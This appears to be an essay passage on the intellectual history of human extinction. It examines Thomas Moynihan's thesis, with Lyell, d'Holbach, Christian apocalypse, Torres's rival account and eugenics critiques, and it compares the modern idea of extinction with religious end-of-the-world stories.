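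Exactly what Lyell expected to return is less certain. In print, he wrote of "genera", which are groups of related species. Rudwick thinks Lyell may have expected very similar species to reappear again and again, rather than identical ones. If so, Lyell could say without contradiction that every species perishes for good and that something like an iguanodon will return.

Moynihan connects Lyell's view with plenitude and asks why, if pterodactyls return, humans would not. Lyell's own account of humans doesn't support this connection. He thought humans had appeared only recently, and he considered whether an observer from another planet would see their effects on the Earth as a break in the constancy of nature. He decided that they were not a break, because what was new about humans was "moral" and not physical. But if the human mind is a novelty outside nature's cycles, we can't assume that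 those cycles would bring it back, even if they brought back the iguanodon.

In his 1830 lithograph *Awful changes*, De la Beche drew a "Professor Ichthyosaur" lecturing to other marine reptiles on the fossil skull of extinct mankind. He meant to ridicule Lyell's cycles, not to predict the end of humanity, but the joke depended on imagining an Earth that continued without people. A few years later, the theologian Edward Nares took the opposite view and declared with relief, "Here then is no extinction for us".

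Moynihan also told 80,000 Hours that Lyell held out for so long because he wanted to explain the past using only causes that geologists can observe today, a rule known as uniformitarianism. Newton's physics, the model for every other science, described processes that could run equally well in either direction, so a planet whose history included unrepeatable gains and losses looked unscientific. Moynihan calls this a form of plenitude because it limits what is possible to what we see happening now. The two ideas are similar, but Lyell was following a rule about good explanations, which he could have dropped without changing his mind about what "possible" means. Plenitude therefore seems more like a conclusion that people kept reaching for different reasons than a single obstacle that lasted from Aristotle to Lyell.

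In the late 1850s Lyell, by then a close friend of Charles Darwin, changed his mind. He wrote in his private notebooks that the law of extinction must be "the same for Man & Animals", and that if evolution was true, people had to face the whole prospect. Evolution removed the mechanism his earlier view depended on, because if every species descends from an earlier one, a warm climate cannot produce iguanodons without suitable ancestors, and the same is true of humans.

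Moynihan concludes that Lyell now realised what was at stake in our extinction. The notebooks don't fully support this. Lyell had stopped believing that humanity would return, but he had come to expect that "more intellectual beings" would take our place, so he didn't think intelligence would be lost for good.

### D'Holbach's shorter route

In the 1770s, some eighty years before those notebooks, Baron d'Holbach had gone further than Lyell. He expected our species to disappear for good with the Earth because he thought this planet's particular conditions had produced it. According to The Conversation, he ridiculed the idea of people like us on other planets and said that this belief, along with the belief that the cosmos is full of moral value, had kept people from seeing that humanity could disappear.

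Comparing d'Holbach with Lyell gives the best evidence for Moynihan's claim that background beliefs mattered more than discoveries. D'Holbach wrote before Cuvier had established that any species was extinct, and he had no theory of evolution. Lyell knew far more about fossils, yet for decades he expected the extinct species to return. To conceive of human extinction, d'Holbach had to stop assuming that there were people on the other planets, which nobody had ever observed, but he needed no new facts about the Earth.

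### If the universe is infinite

D'Holbach may have been wrong about the rest of the universe, and plenitude may be true after all. Some cosmologists think that space is infinite and that a region of any given size can have only finitely many histories. If both are true, and conditions vary enough from place to place, every possible history happens somewhere, including ours. *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe* similarly argues that chance fluctuations or new cosmic inflations will eventually produce infinitely many more galaxies.

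This would cause problems for ethics as well as for history. *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom, 2011) considers theories on which the best act is the one that adds most to the total good. If an infinite universe has happy and unhappy people throughout it, it contains an infinite amount of good and an infinite amount of bad. Anything we do changes these amounts by some finite number *n*, and in standard arithmetic ∞ + *n* = ∞. Bostrom concludes that, on these theories, it appears we cannot change the value of the world. Preventing human extinction would then add nothing to the total. Moynihan thinks cosmic nonchalance leads to the same paralysis.

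In the 80,000 Hours interview, Moynihan replies that even if the universe is infinite, the part we can affect almost certainly isn't. Within that part, human history depends on so many accidents that it is very unlikely to happen twice. This is a good answer to Diderot, who expected humans to reappear on Earth, but it would be weaker if time were endless, since even a very unlikely event can recur given enough time.

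Bostrom's argument already assumes that we can affect only a finite amount, and the smallness of our region creates the problem, so Moynihan's reply does not answer it. The reply works only for someone who asks what difference an action makes to those it can reach, instead of asking about the total. That seems a reasonable question, since an exact copy of a drowning child in a distant galaxy does nothing for the child drowning here. But this is a view about what matters, which cosmology cannot settle.

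## Why a religious apocalypse is not extinction

Christians had their own reason to believe that the total good was safe. Many expected the world to end, perhaps within their lifetimes, but they thought its end would complete God's plan. Moynihan therefore treats apocalypse and extinction as different ideas. He told 80,000 Hours that apocalypse "secures a sense of an ending", whereas extinction "anticipates the ending of sense". This distinction is his reply to the objection that people who had predicted the end of the world for thousands of years could surely imagine human extinction.

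The formula echoes the title of *The Sense of an Ending* (1967), by the literary critic Frank Kermode. According to Emergence Magazine's *Beginning with the End*, Kermode thought people want to believe that time has a shape, as a life does, and that they live at a privileged point in it. People who expect an apocalypse can believe this, because they see history as a story with a last chapter, with God and the saved still there to understand it at the end. After extinction, nobody would be left to do so. In FUTURES Podcast's *Humanity's Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, Moynihan calls extinction "the end of all ability to retrospect", including the ability to regret whatever mistakes caused it.

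### Four stories of the end

Moynihan distinguishes a religious apocalypse from extinction by whether the end has a moral meaning, whether anything of value survives, whether the physical world goes on, and whether the outcome is certain beforehand.

| Story | Moral meaning | What of value survives | Physical world | Certain beforehand? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Last Judgement** | God rewards the good and punishes the wicked | The saved | A new heaven and earth replace it | Yes |
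| **Aztec five suns** | The world depends on sacrifices to the gods | On one reading, nothing | It ends too | No, sacrifices keep it going |
| **Byron, "Darkness" (1816)** | None | Nothing | A dead Earth remains | Nobody foretells it |
| **Mary Shelley, *The Last Man* (1826)** | None | Animals and plants | It goes on much as before | People try to stop the plague, but the story is a prophecy |

The Last Judgement differs most from extinction, while the Aztec myth comes much closer. The Aztecs believed that four earlier worlds, or suns, had perished and that they lived in the fifth. Moynihan has seen people claim that no further universe would follow, and he finds the myth "quite nihilistic". He still doesn't count it as extinction, because the whole cosmos ends with humanity and the cosmos depends on human offerings to survive. But the offerings don't fit his general contrast between apocalypse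 and extinction. If sacrifices keep the world going, its end isn't certain, and an Aztec priest would have thought that everything was at stake in his work.

Byron wrote "Darkness" a year after the eruption of Mount Tambora, whose dust, according to Moynihan, nearly blotted out the sun. In the poem the sun goes out, people burn their homes and forests for light, and the Earth becomes "Seasonless, herbless, treeless, manless, lifeless". Moynihan considers Shelley's novel the more mature work because the rest of nature survives the plague, so humanity dies without "cosmic pomp and circumstance". In RealClearBooks' *The End of Us*, he quotes the Italian poet Giacomo Leopardi, who similarly wrote in 1836 that the Earth would not "feel that there is anything missing" without us.

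Yet Moynihan's definition of extinction requires only that the physical universe carry on aimlessly, as it does in Byron's poem, where the stars no longer shine but still wander through space. By that standard, Byron depicted human extinction ten years before Shelley. Her novel is also closer to an apocalypse than Moynihan's summary suggests. In the introduction, the narrator pieces the story together from prophecies on leaves in the Sibyl's cave near Naples. The novel ends with the last man still alive and about to set sail, hoping to find a companion.

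### Pope's lamb

Belief in providence could make even the destruction of the Earth acceptable. In *An Essay on Man* (1733–34), the English poet Alexander Pope describes a lamb that "licks the hand just rais'd to shed his blood". The lamb is happy because it doesn't know what is coming, and Pope thinks God was kind to leave us just as ignorant. Pope's God watches with an "equal eye" whether a bubble bursts or a world does. Moynihan, who calls the comparison with the lamb barbaric, takes Pope to mean that the Earth's destruction will serve a good end and that we are better off not knowing when it will happen.

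Pope uses the lamb to illustrate our ignorance of our own fate, not specifically to justify the end of the world. But the passage does support Moynihan's larger point. Pope could picture a world bursting like a bubble without alarm because he believed that "Whatever is, is right". He also imagined living beings around other stars, but his calm didn't depend on them. His faith in providence let him accept the end of the world without thinking it impossible.

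Belief in providence doesn't have to produce this calm. Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, compares extinction with road accidents. A Christian may believe that every accident accords with God's will, but still has to stop at red lights and check the brakes, because God's purposes are unknown and so can't guide action. Riedener thinks the same applies to extinction. God's promise to Noah, which some Christians might cite as reassurance, only rules out another flood.

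### A future a few pages long

Christians who expected the world to end soon saw little earthly future to lose. Moynihan says most people in the Middle Ages thought the end would come very soon and considered this a good thing. Sects that wanted to bring on the end became a problem for the Church as it grew rich and stable, and authorities such as Augustine argued that the end was not imminent.

Augustine left the date open but gave people little more to hope for on Earth. In *The City of God*, from the early fifth century, he cites Christ's warning that the disciples could not know the times, and he tells people who count the remaining years to relax their fingers. He interprets the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation as the present age of the Church, so believers had no earthly golden age to wait for. He also divides history into six ages and places himself in the sixth,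 which might be long but would last until the Judgement, so nobody needed to plan for a better age after it.

Moynihan's most vivid example is a chronicle from the 1400s that covered all of history, including the future, and left four blank pages for readers to fill in before the end of time. He doesn't name it, but it is probably the Nuremberg Chronicle of 1493. According to the Royal Collection Trust, it follows Augustine's six ages and has three blank leaves at the end of the sixth, which is six pages rather than four. The Metropolitan Museum of Art describes a final section on the Last Days.

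The chronicle covers the sixth age up to 1493 in about 160 leaves, or roughly nine years to a leaf. At that rate, the blank leaves would hold about 27 years. This is weak evidence of when anyone expected the end, since chroniclers usually give recent events more space and paper was expensive. But it fits Moynihan's picture of a short future whose ending was already set.

### What a believer had to lose

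Moynihan concludes that in an apocalypse "nothing's really at stake". This can only be a claim about the total good, because people who feared hell would have said that an eternity of torment depended on how they lived and whether they repented. Moynihan regards such losses as local, since God's final sorting of souls still brings about the ultimate good even if a person turns out badly.

A belief in the Last Judgement does not by itself remove the stakes from human choices. If punishing the wicked makes the universe as good as saving them would have done, nobody's choices affect its total value. But if God would rather save everyone, and each damned soul is a real loss, the total depends on what people do. A Christian could therefore expect the apocalypse without believing that the universe's total value is invariable.

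The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, told Moynihan that he knows religious people who worry about extinction much as he does. They believe God gave humans free will, which has to include the ability to fail. They reason that God hasn't ended poverty, so he might not stop an asteroid either. Moynihan had just called existential risk "absolutely incompatible" with the wider claims of religion, but he agreed that believers could reason this way. He quoted John Milton's *Paradise Lost* (1667), in which God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall".

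Milton published that line more than eighty years before the first speculations about extinction as a natural event, so Christians already had a way to think of humanity's fate as depending partly on its own choices. In the poem, however, God plans to redeem humanity after the fall, and Adam and Eve's failure can't prevent that. To conceive of extinction, a reader of Milton has to suppose that no rescue will come.

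Riedener also draws on Thomas Aquinas, who held that humanity as a whole has a duty to have children, though individuals may remain celibate. Aquinas also thought that decisions about life and death belong to God, and that humans are the most valuable creatures in the physical world because God made them in his image. Riedener concludes that driving ourselves extinct would be a complete failure of our purpose, an enormous act of pride and a loss to the whole of creation. He was responding to Bostrom and other modern authors, so his argument isn't evidence of what anyone thought in the thirteenth century. But it shows that a Christian can care about extinction without giving up Aquinas's main beliefs.

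Christians had discussed the end of human reproduction much earlier. In *On the Good of Marriage*, from about 401, Augustine mentions people who asked how the human race would survive if everyone gave up sex. He replied that he wished everyone would, for the right reasons, because the City of God would fill up and the world would end sooner. The ending he describes isn't extinction in Moynihan's sense, because Augustine expected God's kingdom to follow. But his critics had raised the question of human survival more than thirteen centuries before the 1750s.

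Moynihan has also revised the other half of his contrast, the claim that everything is at stake in extinction. He told 80,000 Hours that in the book he had given humanity "too much unique significance". He now describes extinction as the end of an effort to make the world better for animals and other sentient beings as well as for people. This makes *The Last Man* an awkward model for the "ending of sense", because Shelley's animals survive. Some of what matters survives with them, even if nobody is left to improve their lives, whereas nothing of value remains on Byron's dead planet.

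### Christianity or plenitude

Émile Torres, who wrote the rival history *Human Extinction* (2023), accepts the contrast between apocalypse and extinction but gives Christianity a larger role in making extinction unthinkable. Greeks such as Xenophanes could imagine humanity disappearing for a while, but Torres argues in Salon that Christianity ruled out even this idea. Christians believed that every human being was immortal. They also believed that God's plan depended on humans, because without them the struggle between good and evil could never end and nobody could right the world's wrongs. On this account, permanent extinction became conceivable only when educated Europeans began to lose their faith in the nineteenth century.

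Moynihan thinks atheism may have been necessary for the modern idea of human extinction but was not sufficient. He says Lucretius and the Arab poet al-Ma'arri, who died in 1057, both thought in materialist terms without grasping human extinction or how bad it would be. Diderot is a better example, because he was an atheist and still expected humans to come back after dying out. Atheism isn't necessary for the idea today, since Riedener's argument starts from Christian premises and Wiblin knows believers who fear extinction, though they may have learned of the idea from a secular culture.

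The argument from immortality is weaker than Torres suggests. "Humanity" can mean either all human souls or the living species. Christians knew that bodies die, so they could have pictured an Earth on which every human body had died. Belief in immortality would have made this less terrible without making it inconceivable. Belief in God's plan was a stronger obstacle to imagining extinction, because the plan required people to be living on Earth until the Judgement.

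Torres also dates the change rather late, writing that few people took any global catastrophe seriously before the 1850s, when physicists realised that the sun would burn out. But in 1773 the French astronomer Joseph Lalande calculated the chance that a comet crossing the Earth's orbit would hit us, and Moynihan says that such forecasts caused panic in Paris. Some Parisians may have feared God's judgement more than extinction. British literature is better evidence. In *Apocalypse, Constantly*, a 2025 essay in The Atlantic, Adam Kirsch notes that two other works called "The Last Man" came out in Britain in the same year as Shelley's, when the subject already seemed stale.

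Each account explains some periods better than others. Recurrent plenitude can explain why pre-Christian Greeks expected humanity to return, which Christianity can't. After about 1300, when logicians had another way to define possibility, Christian belief is the better explanation. The two accounts also overlap, because Christians had adopted the great chain of being. *The Naked Apocalypse* (2025), an essay on the blog Collapse of Industrial Civilization, treats the chain, immortality and humanity's role in the end times as three interlocking beliefs.

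### Extinction with a moral

Moynihan's *X-Risk* presents the discovery of human extinction as a triumph of Enlightenment reason. In *Elites Against Extinction*, a review of the book, Tyler Harper (2021) replies that extinction was also a favourite subject of the eugenics movement, and points out that the word "eugenics" never appears in *X-Risk*.

According to Harper, Darwin made extinction seem ordinary and gradual, so people began to see it as a long-term danger they could plan against. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton launched the eugenics movement in 1883. The English physician Caleb Saleeby declared in 1909 that "eugenics is going to save the world", and in 1936 the biologist Julian Huxley warned that without it "Humanity will gradually destroy itself". Moynihan praises J.B.S. Haldane's ideas about directing human evolution and growing embryos outside the womb, but Harper says Moynihan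 leaves out that Haldane wanted artificial wombs for eugenic purposes.

This is a serious omission from a history of how people came to care about extinction. It doesn't affect the claim about plenitude, since the eugenicists wrote long after the idea of human extinction had appeared. But it complicates the contrast with apocalypse, because these writers didn't think of extinction as meaningless. They blamed the danger on people they considered unfit, and some thought they had a mission to save the world from it.

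Sadiah Qureshi's *Vanished* (2025), a history of extinction and empire, gives earlier examples. Its publisher, Penguin, says that extinction went from "theologically dangerous" to seemingly inevitable, which fits Torres's emphasis on religion. According to the Royal Society, Europeans and Americans then used the idea that extinction was natural to justify persecution and genocide. They predicted that peoples such as the Beothuk of Newfoundland and Aboriginal Australians were doomed to die out. Treating these deaths as a law of nature excused the people who caused them, much as Pope's idea of providence excused whatever happened.

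Moynihan describes something similar in Victorian science. He told 80,000 Hours that Darwin's contemporaries thought species "kind of deserve" to go extinct, because better ones replace them. Even experts described the dinosaurs as degenerate until the 1980s, when evidence that an asteroid had killed them made their extinction look like bad luck. Moynihan's definition requires extinction to be meaningless. By that definition, many Victorians who knew about extinct species had still not fully conceived of extinction.

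### Apocalypse in secular form

Some writers regard the modern idea of extinction as a secular version of the religious apocalypse, because people kept finding moral lessons in extinction. Kirsch argues in the Atlantic essay that modern stories of human extinction use scientific terms but express fears "much older than science". In 1844 the Russian writer Vladimir Odoevsky imagined an overcrowded humanity that has run out of resources and welcomes a "Last Messiah", who tells everyone to blow up the planet. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes a techno-utopian dream in which the world is broken, the body is doomed to die, and technology will save us from both. This dream closely resembles the Christian promise of salvation.

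Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds a common social pattern in fears about overpopulation, global warming and artificial intelligence, and remarks that the demand for such apocalypses far exceeds the supply. In a later essay, *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, Harper argues that apocalyptic anxiety is a lasting part of human culture that flares up into short "extinction panics" when science, technology or world politics changes quickly, then dies down.

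Moynihan rejects the comparison. Urbanomic, which published his book *X-Risk*, says on its page for the book that existential risk is "far from being a secular reprise" of religious prophecy. Moynihan grants some similarities, since people have always been inclined to think they live in the most important time, and floods and volcanoes have featured in stories of the end from very early on. For him, the main difference is that a prophecy fixes the end in advance, whereas a risk may never happen.

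Both sides can be right, because Kirsch is writing about people's fears and Moynihan about their beliefs, and people can feel an old fear about a new idea. We also can't judge whether the danger is real from the age of the fear, and Palladium agrees that each prediction needs evaluating on its own merits. The resemblance is at most a reason to be careful when we feel sure that our own time is the decisive one.

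The objection is more troublesome for Moynihan's story about the discovery of extinction. Harper quotes him as saying that humans have a "vocation" to free themselves from their own extinction. This gives history a purpose and a possible deliverance, which is close to the shape Kermode said people want time to have. Moynihan could reply that the purpose belongs to living people who can try to prevent extinction, but who lack the guarantee of success that a believer in the Last Judgement had.
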